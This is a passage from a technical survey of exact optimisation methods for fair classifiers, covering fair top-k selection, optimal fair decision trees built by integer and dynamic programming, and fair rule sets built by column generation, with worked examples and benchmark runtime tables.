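The Law School result is less impressive than it looks because an older method that only reweights the training cases achieved an accuracy of 0.899 and a gap of 0.013. The result on Communities and Crime is poor. The task is to identify communities above the 70th percentile for crime, so predicting "low" for every community would be right about 70% of the time with no gap. Label flipping was less accurate than that and still had a gap of 0.093. Without a lower bound on the loss, we cannot tell whether the search stopped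 too early or the flipped labels were a bad target.

Flipping labels also makes sense only if one believes the original labels are biased. Bandi and colleagues describe a hospital study in which 21.5% of white patients and 12.1% of Black patients went to post-acute care after discharge. A model trained with their method recommended such care for 15.9% of both groups. That is an improvement if the old decisions reflected unequal treatment, but if the groups' medical needs differed, some patients would get the wrong care.

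### Choosing a fair top k

Some institutions have a fixed number of places and want a single scoring formula for everyone. Cai (2026), in *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection*, gives the example of a college that admits the 500 applicants with the highest average of school grades and test scores. This selects 150 women and 30 Black applicants, but the college wants at least 200 women and 50 Black applicants. A small change in the weights, such as 0.54 for grades and 0.46 for tests, might be enough, and the college wants the smallest change that works. Using the same formula for all applicants avoids the legal risk of separate criteria for different groups.

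The MILP again has one binary variable per candidate, equal to 1 if the candidate is selected. The variables must add up to k, and their sum within each protected group must lie between two limits. Because k is fixed, a group's share of the places is linear in these variables. If the attributes lie between 0 and 1 and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, every score also lies between 0 and 1, so M = 1 is large enough.

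The competing method is geometric. With two attributes, let w be the weight on the first and 1 − w the weight on the second. Each candidate's score is then a straight line in w, and the top k can change only where two lines cross. An algorithm can examine every possible top k by sweeping through the permitted values of w and updating the group counts whenever the top k changes. With more attributes, it moves from one selection to the next by swapping a selected candidate for an unselected one, and solves a small linear program to check that some permitted weights produce the new selection.

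Both methods are exact, but their running times grow differently. Cai's earlier paper, *Finding a Fair Scoring Function for Top-k Selection* (2025), gives a best running time for the geometric approach that grows as n^⌊d/2⌋ · k^⌈d/2⌉ for n candidates and d attributes, where ⌊ ⌋ rounds down and ⌈ ⌉ rounds up. With 10,000 candidates and k = 50, this is 2.5 × 10⁷ for three attributes but about 10¹⁷ for six. A MILP solver has no useful guarantee on how its running time grows.

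Cai tested the geometric method and the MILP on the entrance examination scores of 384,977 Indian engineering applicants, using three attributes, and on 7,214 defendants from COMPAS, using six. An initial step reduced the data. For example, a candidate whom at least k others beat on every attribute cannot reach the top k, so the MILP needs no variable for them. The geometric method was faster for small k, especially on the examination data. The MILP did better on COMPAS, where the geometric method did not finish within the 20-hour limit at k = 100. Cai recommends the geometric method for small k and the MILP for large k, switching at a lower k when there are more attributes.

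If many candidates tie at the cut-off score, the institution has to choose among them, and some choices may satisfy the limits when others don't. Cai proves that with an arbitrary number of overlapping protected groups, even checking whether a given formula allows a fair choice is NP-hard. If everyone ties, the check is whether k people can represent every group, which is the classic hard problem of set cover. With only a few groups and a small k, the check is fast, because candidates with the same group memberships are interchangeable.

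The COMPAS experiments also show the value of proving that no solution exists. Cai drew 50 random sets of weights, and 45 of them violated the limits for three protected groups at k = 50. When each weight could change by at most 0.05, fair weights existed in only seven of the 45 cases. In the other 38, the designer would have to allow larger changes or reconsider the limits. The MILP and the geometric method found the same optimal values, which is a useful check because the two programs are very different.

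However, the closest fair formula lies on the edge of the region of fair weights, so a tiny move back towards the original weights makes the selection unfair again. Cai therefore offers a second objective that minimises the loss in the selected candidates' total score under the original formula. Many weights give the same top k and hence the same loss, so the designer can choose weights well inside the region. In the seven solvable cases, the average loss was 0.08%, compared with 1.2% for an earlier version of the MILP that accepted any fair formula it found.

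## Decision trees: integer programming and dynamic programming

The depth of a decision tree is the largest number of yes-or-no questions applied to any one case. Small trees suit sensitive decisions because the people affected can read the whole rule. Mixed-integer programs can find the best fair tree of a given depth, but specialised algorithms can give the same guarantee of optimality thousands of times faster.

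### Why greedy tree building misses the best fair tree

Decision trees are usually built greedily. The best-known algorithm, CART, picks the question that best separates the labels, splits the data by the answer, and repeats this within each part, without revising earlier questions.

For the eight applicants, CART would first ask whether x is at least 6. Everyone above that cut-off is qualified, and only one of the five people below it is. But this is a poor start if we want a tree of depth two that satisfies demographic parity at ε = 0.25. One of the best such trees first asks whether x is at least 4:

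- If so, it accepts the applicant if x is at least 5.
- If not, it accepts the applicant if x is at least 3.

This tree accepts x = 8, 7, 6, 5 and 3 and makes one error. No fair tree does better, because a perfect classifier has a gap of 0.5. If the first question is whether x is at least 6, every fair tree of depth two makes at least two errors. Reaching one error would take two more questions about the lower five applicants, and depth two allows only one.

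Faisal Kamiran and colleagues proposed a fairer greedy rule in 2010. It combines a measure of how much the answer to a question reveals about the label with a measure of how much it reveals about the group. In our example, subtracting the group measure makes the tree start with x ≥ 3, and adding it makes the tree start with x ≥ 6. Either way, the tree makes at least two errors. According to van der Linden, de Weerdt and Demirović, in *Fair and Optimal Decision Trees* (2022), Kamiran and colleagues saw no significant improvement from combining the measures. They therefore added a step that changes the answers at some leaves of the finished tree to reduce the gap while losing as little accuracy as possible.

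Researchers still develop greedy methods of this kind. *Software Engineering Principles for Fairer Systems* (2025) presents an algorithm called GroupCART and describes a family of trees that choose questions by several criteria at once. These methods are fast, but they score each question by its effect on one part of the data, while the fairness gap depends on all the leaves together.

### From big-M constraints to flows

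In 2017, Sicco Verwer and Yingqian Zhang published the first integer program for fair trees, which penalized unfairness in its objective. Van der Linden and colleagues recount that it could find a fair tree of depth three for 1,000 people in 15 minutes if it started from a CART tree. Verwer and Zhang did not report proving that such a tree was optimal.

The 2019 program of Aghaei and colleagues, which also used a penalty, could split on numerical features directly, but it needed big-M constraints to link each person's path to the cut-off at every node (a point where the tree tests a feature or assigns a prediction). In *Strong Optimal Classification Trees*, Aghaei and colleagues removed these constraints by treating each person as one unit of flow that enters at the top of the tree and exits at a node that assigns a prediction. This formulation requires every feature to be a yes-or-no question,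 so a numerical feature must be converted into a list of questions such as "x ≥ 2" and "x ≥ 3".

The program has three kinds of variable:

- b(n, f) is 1 if node n asks question f.
- w(n, k) is 1 if node n gives answer k, where k = 1 means accept and k = 0 means reject.
- z is the flow of one person along one branch, or from a node to an answer.

The constraints make the flows follow the tree:

1. Each node in use either asks one question or gives one answer.
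2. One unit of flow enters the top node for each person, and the flow into every node equals the flow out.
3. A person's flow along the "no" branch of node n is at most the sum of b(n, f) over the questions that this person answers with no. The "yes" branch has a matching limit.
4. A person's flow from node n to answer k is at most w(n, k).

The applicant with x = 3 satisfies x ≥ 2 and x ≥ 3 but none of the conditions from x ≥ 4 to x ≥ 8. If the top node tests whether x ≥ 4, the limit is 1 on the no branch and 0 on the yes branch, so this applicant must take the no branch. If the next node tests whether x ≥ 3, the applicant takes its yes branch and reaches a leaf that accepts. These limits are always 0 or 1, so the program needs no large constant.

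Fairness constraints are then easy to add. A group's acceptance rate is the total flow from its members to the accepting answer, divided by the group's size, so the linear inequalities described earlier apply unchanged.

Once the question and answer variables are whole numbers, each person has only one open path, so the flows are whole numbers without a separate constraint. The solver therefore needs to branch only on the question and answer variables, whose number does not grow with the number of people. But the flows still make each linear program large. A tree of depth two has 21 flow variables per person, or about 950,000 for a version of the Adult dataset with 45,222 people.

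### Benders decomposition

Without a fairness constraint, people's flows affect one another only through the choice of tree. Benders decomposition uses this to keep the flows out of the main program:

1. The main program chooses the questions and answers. It has one variable gᵢ per person, which is 1 if person i gets the right decision, and it starts by assuming that everyone does.
2. For each tree that the main program proposes, the algorithm follows every person from the top node to a leaf.
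3. If gᵢ = 1 but person i gets the wrong decision, the algorithm adds a constraint that states what would have to change.
4. The search continues until no such constraint is missing.

Suppose the main program proposes a tree with the single question "x ≥ 6", which wrongly rejects the applicant with x = 3. The new constraint is

g₃ ≤ b(top, x ≥ 2) + b(top, x ≥ 3) + w("no" leaf, accept).

To classify this applicant correctly, the tree must either use a test that sends them to the other leaf or predict acceptance at the leaf they reach now. Aghaei and colleagues prove that constraints generated this way are as tight as possible.

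The 31-fold speed-up mentioned earlier comes from their test on 240 problems without fairness constraints, drawn from 12 datasets of up to 3,196 people. They compared the decomposition with a local search that took only seconds per problem. The decomposition proved optimality on 143 problems, and the local search found an optimal tree for 117 of these and a worse one for the other 26. Over all 240 problems, the decomposition found the better tree 61 times and the local search 41 times. The local search was therefore a good choice for speed, but it missed the optimum in almost one in five of the problems where the optimum is known.

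With a fairness constraint, the program could also improve its objective value by counting correct decisions as wrong, as described earlier for big-M constraints. One remedy would be a second set of constraints that limits when a decision can be counted as wrong.

### FairOCT on three datasets

In *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023) use the full flow program and call the version with fairness constraints FairOCT. They add five criteria, including one that compares acceptance rates only among people with the same value of a legitimate factor, such as the number of previous crimes.

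The printed program needs correcting because it allows at most one unit of flow to enter for each person, which lets the solver leave someone out. For the eight applicants, it could choose the perfect tree of depth two, leave out one accepted applicant from A, and report one error and a gap of 0.25, when the true gap would be 0.5. Requiring exactly one unit, as *Strong Optimal Classification Trees* does for fair trees, fixes this.

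The experiments used COMPAS (6,172 people), Adult (30,162) and German credit (1,000), with tolerances from 0.01 to 0.55. Jo and colleagues used five random splits of each dataset, with three quarters of the people for training. For Adult, they trained FairOCT on only 2,700 people because of the computing cost. Each run had a limit of three hours, or 10,800 seconds. These are the average times in seconds:

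| Method | COMPAS | Adult | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairOCT, depth one | 145 | 93 | 27 |
| FairOCT, depth two | 3,015 | 8,371 | 6,645 |
| FairOCT, depth three | 10,798 | 10,800 | 10,800 |
| 2019 program, depth one | 2,211 | 9,516 | 612 |
| 2019 program, depth two | 10,800 | 10,800 | 10,800 |
| Kamiran and colleagues' heuristic | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.2 |

The paper does not report the share of problems solved to optimality, but its averages and standard deviations imply bounds on that share. At depth two, FairOCT must have finished within the time limit in at least 93% of runs on COMPAS, 84% on German credit and 52% on Adult. At depth three, it finished almost no runs on COMPAS and none on the other two datasets. Trees of depth three performed about as well as smaller ones, which Jo and colleagues attribute mainly to these unfinished searches.

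Even so, FairOCT beat Kamiran and colleagues' greedy heuristic in every experiment with two groups and the same definition of unfairness. Its test accuracy at a given gap was 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points higher on average, depending on the splitting rule. In an earlier test at depth two, reported by Jo, Aghaei and colleagues in *Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees*, FairOCT was ahead in 88.9% of experiments, by an average of 2.3 points across all of them. Since the searches at depth three did not finish, part of the advantage in the later test comes from good incumbents rather than proven optima.

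At the same gap, the best complex model, such as a random forest or a neural network, had a test accuracy about 4.2 points higher on average than FairOCT. This average covers only the gaps that both kinds of model reached. Part of the difference comes from keeping the tree small enough for people to read. A full tree of depth two has seven nodes, while the random forests for COMPAS had about 59,000. The difference also includes the effects of unfinished searches and, on Adult, of less training data, so using a small tree may reduce accuracy by less than 4.2 points.

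Jo and colleagues also report that no other method consistently reached gaps below 0.05. They omitted Hardt and colleagues' post-processing from most of the plots because its gaps were around 0.6 to 0.9. That method is designed to equalise rates between groups, so gaps this large suggest a problem with how they ran or measured it, which weakens the evidence from the comparison.

### Solving a tree one part at a time

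Dynamic programming makes use of the tree's own structure. After the first question, the people who answer yes and those who answer no go to separate subtrees. Without a fairness constraint, we can find the best subtree for each part independently. If T(D, d) is the lowest number of errors on a set of people D with at most d questions in a row, then

- T(D, 0) is the smaller of the numbers of people in D with label 1 and label 0
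- T(D, d) is the minimum, over all questions, of T(those who answer yes, d − 1) + T(those who answer no, d − 1).

The algorithm saves work by storing results. Asking questions 1 and 2 in either order leads to the same sets of people, so the algorithm solves for each set only once. With 17 yes-or-no features, there are about 3 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose the 15 questions in a full tree of depth four. But a leaf at that depth depends only on which four questions were asked and how they were answered, not on their order, so there are only 38,080 possible leaves.

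A fairness constraint breaks this independence. The imbalance of a leaf that accepts is the fraction of group A that reaches it minus the fraction of group B that does, and the imbalance of a leaf that rejects is zero. The tree's imbalance is the sum over its leaves, and demographic parity limits the absolute value of that sum. A subtree that favours A may be acceptable if another favours B by a similar amount, so we cannot tell which subtree is best without knowing the rest of the tree.

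In the best fair tree for the eight applicants, the subtree for x ≥ 4 accepts three people from A and one from B, which gives an imbalance of 0.5. The subtree for x < 4 accepts one person from B, which gives an imbalance of −0.25. The total is 0.25, which equals the tolerance. If we required each subtree to be fair on its own, we would reject this tree.

### Bounds on the rest of the tree

DPF, the algorithm of van der Linden and colleagues, keeps several options for each subtree instead of one, and represents each option by its errors and its imbalance. To limit the number of options, it calculates the lowest and highest imbalance that the rest of the tree could add.

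Suppose that the first question is whether x is at least 4 and that we have already solved the lower part. With one more question, the lower part can add any imbalance from −0.25 to 0. The upper part can accept ten different sets of people, but these give only six different pairs:

| Accepted, among those with x ≥ 4 | Errors | Imbalance | Final imbalance | Result at ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
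| 8, 7, 6 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 to 0.75 | discard: cannot become fair |
| 8, 7, 6, 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.5 | keep |
| all five | 2 | 0.25 | 0 to 0.25 | keep |
| nobody | 3 | 0 | −0.25 to 0 | keep |
| 4 | 4 | −0.25 | −0.5 to −0.25 | discard: "all five" is better |
| 5, 4 | 5 | −0.5 | −0.75 to −0.5 | discard: cannot become fair |

DPF discards an option for either of two reasons:

- No permitted imbalance elsewhere can bring the total within the tolerance. This removes the subtree with no errors, which an algorithm that ignored fairness would have chosen.
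- Another option makes no more errors, and its worst possible final gap is no larger than the best possible gap of the option in question. Accepting all five people makes two errors and ends with a gap of at most 0.25. Accepting only x = 4 makes four errors and ends with a gap of at least 0.25, so it is never worth keeping.

DPF then combines the remaining options with those from the lower part. The best permitted combination accepts x = 8, 7, 6 and 5 in the upper part and x = 3 in the lower part, and has one error in total.

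Tighter bounds can let DPF discard more options, as in branch and bound. If we had not yet solved the lower part, we could still bound its imbalance by counting its members, one from A and two from B. The most extreme decisions would accept only the person from A or only the two from B, so the imbalance would lie between −0.5 and 0.25. With that wider range, the final imbalance of the first option could be as low as 0.25, and DPF would have to keep it. Stored solutions give tighter ranges than counts, so DPF uses them when it has them.

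The same method can return every trade-off worth considering. For the eight applicants at depth two, the trade-offs are zero errors with a gap of 0.5, one error with a gap of 0.25, and two errors with no gap. Using a penalty or a single tolerance would produce these one at a time. On COMPAS at depth two, DPF found all 29 trade-offs in about 0.12 seconds.

### Runtimes at a tolerance of 1%

Van der Linden and colleagues compared DPF with FairOCT on 12 datasets under demographic parity with ε = 0.01. Both methods had one hour and one processor thread, and Gurobi 9.0 solved the integer program. Times are in seconds:

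| Dataset | People | Features | FairOCT, depth 2 | DPF, depth 2 | DPF, depth 3 | DPF, depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 45,222 | 17 | over 3,600 | under 1 | under 1 | 1,012 |
| Bank Marketing | 45,211 | 46 | over 3,600 | under 1 | 2 | over 3,600 |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 97 | over 3,600 | under 1 | 4 | 1,261 |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | 9 | over 3,600 | under 1 | under 1 | 9 |
| COMPAS, violent crime | 4,020 | 9 | 1,594 | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 |
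| Dutch census | 60,420 | 58 | over 3,600 | under 1 | 5 | over 3,600 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 69 | over 3,600 | under 1 | 2 | 741 |
| KDD census | 284,556 | 117 | out of memory | under 1 | 32 | over 3,600 |
| OULAD (students) | 21,562 | 45 | over 3,600 | under 1 | 3 | over 3,600 |
| Ricci (promotions) | 118 | 4 | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 |
| Students, mathematics | 395 | 55 | 284 | under 1 | under 1 | 24 |
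| Students, Portuguese | 649 | 55 | 866 | under 1 | under 1 | 32 |

FairOCT finished only four of the 12 problems at depth two. DPF solved all 12 at depth three within a minute and eight at depth four within an hour. Much of DPF's speed comes from its fairness bounds. Without its pruning rules, it solved only four datasets at depth four, and it took over an hour on COMPAS instead of nine seconds.

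DPF's developers ran this comparison themselves, with an older version of Gurobi and apparently without Benders decomposition. A better set-up would help the integer program, but DPF was at least 3,600 times faster on Adult at depth two. If MILP algorithms kept getting faster at their long-run rate of 22% a year, a 3,600-fold speed-up would take about 41 years.

A global guarantee therefore does not require a MILP. DPF proves optimality by examining each possible subtree or discarding it with a valid bound, which is the same logic as branch and bound. It is faster because it uses the fact that the same subproblems recur many times within a tree, while a general solver works only with variables and linear constraints. DPF also works mostly with counts of people, and in its developers' tests at depth three, adding people beyond a certain point hardly changed the runtime. The flow program, in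 contrast, grows with every person.

### Yes-or-no features and small trees

DPF handles only small trees and yes-or-no features, and its runtime grows exponentially with the number of features. FairOCT also needs yes-or-no features. This restriction weakens both guarantees, because each tree is optimal only among trees that use the questions the designer supplies. If the only questions for the eight applicants were "x ≥ 6" and "x ≥ 3", the best fair tree of any depth would make two errors instead of one. Supplying every possible cut-off would avoid this, but a numerical feature with 1,000 different values would become 999 questions.

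*Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound* (Brita, van der Linden and Demirović, 2025) presents ConTree, which works on numerical features directly. Moving a cut-off past one person can reduce the number of errors by at most one. If the best tree with a given first cut-off makes 12 more errors than the best tree found so far, no cut-off within 12 people of it can do better, so ConTree skips them all. It can find optimal trees of depth four on datasets where earlier exact methods struggled beyond depth three. Its test accuracy was on average 5% higher than CART's and 0.7% higher than that of optimal trees built from a few coarse cut-offs.

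ConTree maximises accuracy without a fairness constraint. Its skipping rule would remain valid if one were added, because adding a constraint cannot reduce the minimum number of errors. But the rule would skip fewer cut-offs, since the best fair tree found so far usually makes more errors than the best unconstrained one.

The small size of the trees is a more basic limit. Van der Linden and colleagues left two datasets out of their tests because the best tree of depth three was almost the same as giving everyone the majority label. *Local Statistical Parity for the Estimation of Fair Decision Trees* (2025) argues that the shallow depth of exact fair trees severely limits their predictive power. It criticizes a formulation with linear constraints, which it tentatively describes as the only method that ensures group fairness without heuristics. The dynamic programs also ensure group fairness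 without heuristics and reach greater depths, but depth four is still small for a dataset with dozens of useful features.

Another approach is to list many good trees instead of finding one. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) presents an algorithm that lists near-optimal small trees and can stop at any time. A designer could then check each tree's fairness gap, but the list would include a fair tree only if one is nearly as accurate as the best tree.

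### STreeD and the choice of constraints

DPF was built for demographic parity between two groups. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Optimal Decision Trees using Dynamic Programming* (van der Linden, de Weerdt and Demirović, 2023) generalised the approach in a framework called STreeD. The paper shows exactly which objectives and constraints allow an algorithm to solve subtrees separately. The main condition for a constraint is that no optimal tree can contain a subtree that violates it.

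Demographic parity seems to fail this condition, because imbalances can cancel. STreeD avoids the problem by rewriting it. B's acceptance rate is 1 minus its rejection rate RR(B), so AR(A) − AR(B) ≤ ε is the same as

AR(A) + RR(B) ≤ 1 + ε.

Swapping the groups gives the other inequality. Each leaf adds a non-negative amount to these sums, so once a partial tree exceeds the limit, adding more leaves cannot bring it back under. The perfect tree for the eight applicants has AR(A) = 0.75 and RR(B) = 0.75, which sum to 1.5, above the limit of 1.25.

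This rule alone can be weaker than DPF's bounds. In the earlier table, the subtree that accepts x = 8, 7 and 6 and rejects x = 5 and 4 has a sum of 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25. That is just within the limit, so the rule keeps the subtree, although DPF can already discard it. In tests on the same 12 datasets at depths one to three, DPF was the fastest method and STreeD was nearly as fast. Van der Linden and colleagues found STreeD several orders of magnitude faster than both FairOCT and the 2019 program.

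STreeD also handles equal opportunity, which no earlier dynamic program for optimal trees did. The same rewriting works for any limit on a weighted sum of decisions. For example, a precision of at least q in some group is equivalent to

q · FP + (1 − q) · FN ≤ (1 − q) · (people in the group with label 1),

and the left side can only grow as we add leaves. Since STreeD can combine any constraints that meet its conditions, it could in principle enforce equalised odds or cover several groups. The cost is that each constraint adds another number to every partial solution. One option then beats another less often, so the algorithm must keep more of them.

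Integer programming is still better when a constraint applies to the tree as a whole. For example, a lender may want to ask applicants for at most five pieces of information. The flow program of Aghaei and colleagues can enforce this with one extra variable per feature and a limit on the sum of those variables. In a dynamic program, a question counts toward the limit only if no other subtree already asks it, so the subtrees are no longer independent. STreeD is the better method to try first for a small tree with one of the usual fairness criteria, but the flow program is worth its longer runtime when the designer needs a constraint on the whole tree like this one.

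## Rule sets and subgroup fairness: adding rules and constraints as needed

Rule sets, which accept everyone who satisfies at least one rule, are another kind of classifier that people can read in full. The MILP described earlier needs a 0/1 variable for every candidate rule, which is often impossible. For example, a version of the Adult dataset with 249 yes-or-no features allows nearly 8 billion rules with exactly five conditions. Protecting every combination of race, sex, age and other attributes can similarly require too many constraints, as one census dataset has 56 million such subgroups. In both cases, we can start with a small program and add rules or constraints only as needed.

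### The master problem and the Hamming loss

Lawless, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation*, select rules with a MILP that they call the master problem. As before, rₖ is 1 if the program selects rule k. Let eᵢ be 1 if the rule set rejects person i, who has label 1. The program minimises

Σ eᵢ over people with label 1, plus Σ (number of selected rules that person i satisfies) over people with label 0,

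subject to

- eᵢ + Σ rₖ ≥ 1 for each person with label 1, summed over the rules that this person satisfies
- Σ cₖrₖ ≤ C, where cₖ is one plus the number of conditions in rule k, and C is the designer's limit on complexity.

This objective, the Hamming loss, counts a wrongly rejected person once and a wrongly accepted person once for every selected rule they satisfy. Suppose the rules for the eight applicants are "x ≥ 5" and "x between 3 and 5". Together, the rules accept the top six applicants and make two errors, but the Hamming loss is three because the wrongly accepted applicant with x = 5 satisfies both rules.

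Counting true errors would require an extra inequality for each rule that each unqualified person satisfies. The Hamming loss avoids these inequalities, but Lawless and colleagues prove that minimising it can give arbitrarily bad results. In one case from their proof, each of 56 rules accepts a different qualified person and the same two unqualified people. Selecting all 56 rules makes only two errors, but each rule adds two to the Hamming loss and removes one. The loss is therefore lowest when no rules are selected, which results in 56 errors.

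Results were more favorable on real data. Lawless and colleagues used the same candidate rules, taken from random forests, for both objectives and required equal opportunity with ε = 0.025. The results are averages over 100 random splits, with a time limit of 600 seconds. The Default dataset is about whether credit-card customers will fail to pay.

| Dataset | Seconds: Hamming loss | Seconds: error count | Test accuracy: Hamming loss | Test accuracy: error count |
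|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 35.5 | 546.0 | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| COMPAS | 4.0 | 11.4 | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| Default | 3.5 | 12.3 | 77.7% | 77.7% |

The results on the Default dataset are not informative, because predicting that everyone will pay is about 78% accurate. On the other two datasets, using the Hamming loss saved a lot of time without visibly reducing accuracy. The solver stores several permitted solutions as it searches, and Lawless and colleagues keep the one with the fewest true errors, which recovers some of any accuracy lost without extra solving.

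### Pricing new rules

Column generation solves a linear program with too many variables by starting with a few of them and adding others only when they can improve the solution. (Each variable is a column in the table of coefficients, hence the name.) Here, the variables are the rules:

1. Solve the relaxation of the master problem with the current rules, or with none at all.
2. Read off the price of each constraint, which is the amount by which the optimum would fall per unit if the constraint were slightly looser. Solvers compute these prices anyway.
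3. Use the prices to search for a missing rule that would reduce the loss. This search is the pricing problem.
4. Add the rule and return to step 1. Stop when no such rule exists.

Let μᵢ be the price of the constraint for the qualified person i, and λ the price of complexity. The reduced cost of a rule is

(number of unqualified people who satisfy it) − Σ μᵢ over the qualified people who satisfy it + λ × (1 + number of conditions).

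A negative reduced cost means that adding the rule may lower the loss. For the eight applicants with no rules, the loss is four and each qualified applicant has a dual value of 1. With a complexity limit of 6, λ = 0 because the limit is not binding. The best rule is "x ≥ 6", which accepts three qualified people and nobody else, for a reduced cost of −3. Adding it lowers the loss to one. The three accepted applicants now have a dual value of zero, and the applicant with x = 3 still has a dual value of 1. The rule "x ≥ 3" would accept two unqualified people, so its reduced cost is 2 − 1 = 1 and it is not worth adding. The rule "x ≥ 3 and x ≤ 3" has a reduced cost of −1, and adding it lowers the loss to zero.

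The pricing problem is also a MILP, with one 0/1 variable for each condition that the rule might include and one for each person who might satisfy the rule. Lawless and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard. They also warn that if the solver enforces rₖ ≤ 1 as a separate limit, the pricing problem can return the same rule forever, because the formula above leaves out that limit's dual value. They avoid this by dropping the limit while solving the relaxation.

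### How fairness changes the prices

Equal opportunity needs only the variables eᵢ, because the gap in true positive rates equals the gap in false negative rates. The usual pair of inequalities keeps the average eᵢ among qualified people in A within ε of the average in B. As before, the fairness constraint requires an upper limit on each error variable, and Lawless and colleagues use Ceᵢ + 2Σ rₖ ≤ C. This works because every rule has a complexity of at least 2, so no permitted rule set has more than C/2 rules.

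The rule variables do not appear in the two fairness inequalities, but the inequalities still affect which rules the search finds. Suppose ε = 0.25 and the only rule so far is "x ≥ 6". No rule accepts the applicant with x = 3, so the false negative rate in B is 1, and the rate in A must be at least 0.75. The relaxation can use only a quarter of the rule's benefit, so the loss is 3.25. Accepting the applicant with x = 3 would remove one error in B and also let the program accept all three qualified people in A, so that applicant's dual value rises from 1 to 4. The rule "x ≥ 3" then has a reduced cost of 2 − 4 = −2 and is now worth adding, although the narrower rule for x = 3 alone is still better.

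Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates. The master problem counts how many rules each unqualified person satisfies, but not whether that person is accepted, so Lawless and colleagues limit the gap between groups in the average count. The averages can match even when the false positive rates differ widely. Suppose there are ten selected rules and each group has ten unqualified people. In group A, each person satisfies one rule, while in group B, one person satisfies all ten and the others satisfy none. Both averages are 1, but the false positive rates are 1 and 0.1. In tests on Adult, COMPAS and Default, however, the gap in false positive rates on the training data never exceeded the limit, and on COMPAS the constraint was stricter than necessary.

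### Where the optimality guarantee stops

If the search proves that no rule has a negative reduced cost, the solution to the relaxation is optimal over all possible rules. Lawless and colleagues then solve the master problem with whole-number variables, but only over the rules generated so far. They may therefore miss the best rule set, which may contain a rule that was not generated while solving the relaxation. To guarantee finding it, the solver would have to generate new rules within every branch of branch and bound. They consider this method, called branch and price, too slow.

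On datasets of more than a couple of thousand people, they also cut the pricing search short, so the solver may stop before it finds the best rule. On the largest datasets, it often finds no useful rule, so they run the search on a sample of about 2,000 people and some of the features. If that also fails, a greedy heuristic builds rules of up to five conditions, adding one condition at a time.

A lower bound is available even then. At most C/2 rules can enter, and each can improve the relaxation by no more than the best reduced cost, so the Hamming loss is at least

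(current relaxed loss) + (C/2) × (lowest possible reduced cost), rounded up.

After the first rule for the eight applicants, with C = 6 and no fairness constraint, the bound is 1 + 3 × (−1) = −2, which is useless because a loss cannot be negative. The bound becomes informative only when the pricing search is nearly finished. On a dataset of 748 blood donors, Lawless and colleagues showed that their rule set was within 0.7% of the optimum for C = 15, but they could not compute a strong bound for medium or large datasets. They describe column generation with a time limit as a faster heuristic, in contrast to methods that spend hours certifying optimality.

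*Rule Generation for Classification* (Röber, Lumadjeng and colleagues, 2025) gives each rule a weight, so that choosing the weights is an ordinary linear program, and replaces the NP-hard pricing problem with a heuristic based on decision trees. This makes the method fast on large datasets. The paper also extends the fairness constraints to several sensitive attributes and more than two classes.

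### Fair rule sets on three datasets

Lawless and colleagues compared their rule sets with a fair logistic regression by Zafar and colleagues, Hardt and colleagues' post-processing, and the reductions approach of Agarwal and colleagues with decision trees. Without a fairness constraint, the test accuracies were as follows, with the equalised-odds gap in percentage points in brackets:

| Dataset | People | Rule sets | Zafar | Hardt | Reductions |
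|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | 82.5% (7.6) | 85.2% (11.9) | 83.0% (18.2) | 82.4% (11.5) |
| COMPAS | 5,278 | 67.6% (24.1) | 64.6% (47.6) | 65.9% (27.0) | 65.8% (24.9) |
| Default | 30,000 | 82.0% (1.9) | 81.2% (4.2) | 77.9% (0) | 77.9% (0) |

They then varied the fairness limit. The rule sets beat the other methods at every limit on two of the three datasets, and on all three when the gap had to be below 2.5 points. The rule sets also stayed fairly short, with an average complexity of about 11 on COMPAS and Default and 60 on Adult under equal opportunity with ε = 0.01.

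Part of this advantage comes from the weakness of the competing methods, two of which predicted the same class for everyone on Default. A likely reason for the advantage on Adult is that the master problem constrains the rule set's actual decisions, at least for equal opportunity, whereas a surrogate constrains scores. Proven optimality cannot explain it, because Adult is too large for a proof. Exact constraints can therefore be useful even when the search is heuristic.

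The rule sets themselves show something that the averages hide. On one split of COMPAS, the unconstrained rule set was 67.2% accurate, with gaps of 20 points in false negative rates and 22 in false positive rates. With an equalised-odds limit of 0.05, accuracy fell to 65.1% and the gaps to 1 and 3.4 points. The fair rule set predicts that a person will reoffend if a feature called Score Factor is true, the person is under 45, and one of these holds:

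- the person is not Black
- the person is a Black man charged with a misdemeanour.

It therefore flags Black men charged with a misdemeanour but not those charged with a more serious offence, which would be hard to defend in court. It also never flags a Black woman, so its false negative rate for Black women is 100%. (Lawless and colleagues say that this is true of both rule sets, but as printed, the unconstrained one has a rule with no condition on race or sex.) The constraint compared Black defendants with white defendants, and the program met it partly by treating Black men and Black women differently. Adding constraints for each pair of the four combinations of race and sex would solve the problem here, but this approach would not be practical with a dozen attributes.

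### Discarding rule lists that cannot become fair

A rule list is an ordered set of rules in which the first rule that applies to a person determines the prediction, and a default covers everyone else. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) introduced CORELS, a specialised branch-and-bound algorithm that builds lists one rule at a time. Each node of its search tree is a prefix, the first few rules of a list, and CORELS discards a prefix if no list that starts with it can beat the best list found so far. It generally finds an optimal list within seconds and proves optimality within about ten minutes.

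*Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) added fairness constraints in an algorithm called FairCORELS but left efficient bounds on unfairness to later work. FairCORELS rejected unfair lists as it found them but discarded prefixes based on accuracy alone. In *Leveraging Integer Linear Programming to Learn Optimal Fair Rule Lists*, Aïvodji, Ferry and colleagues (2022) improved it with a very small integer program that handles accuracy and fairness together.

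A prefix fixes the predictions for everyone its rules apply to. Later rules can change predictions only for the remaining people, so the prefix sets a range for the number of true positives and false positives in each of the two groups. The integer program's variables are these four numbers. It checks whether any values within the ranges satisfy the fairness constraint and give enough correct predictions to beat the best list found so far. If not, the algorithm discards the prefix and every list that begins with it.

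Suppose the incumbent for the eight applicants accepts the top six, with two errors, and demographic parity applies with ε = 0.25. Consider the prefix

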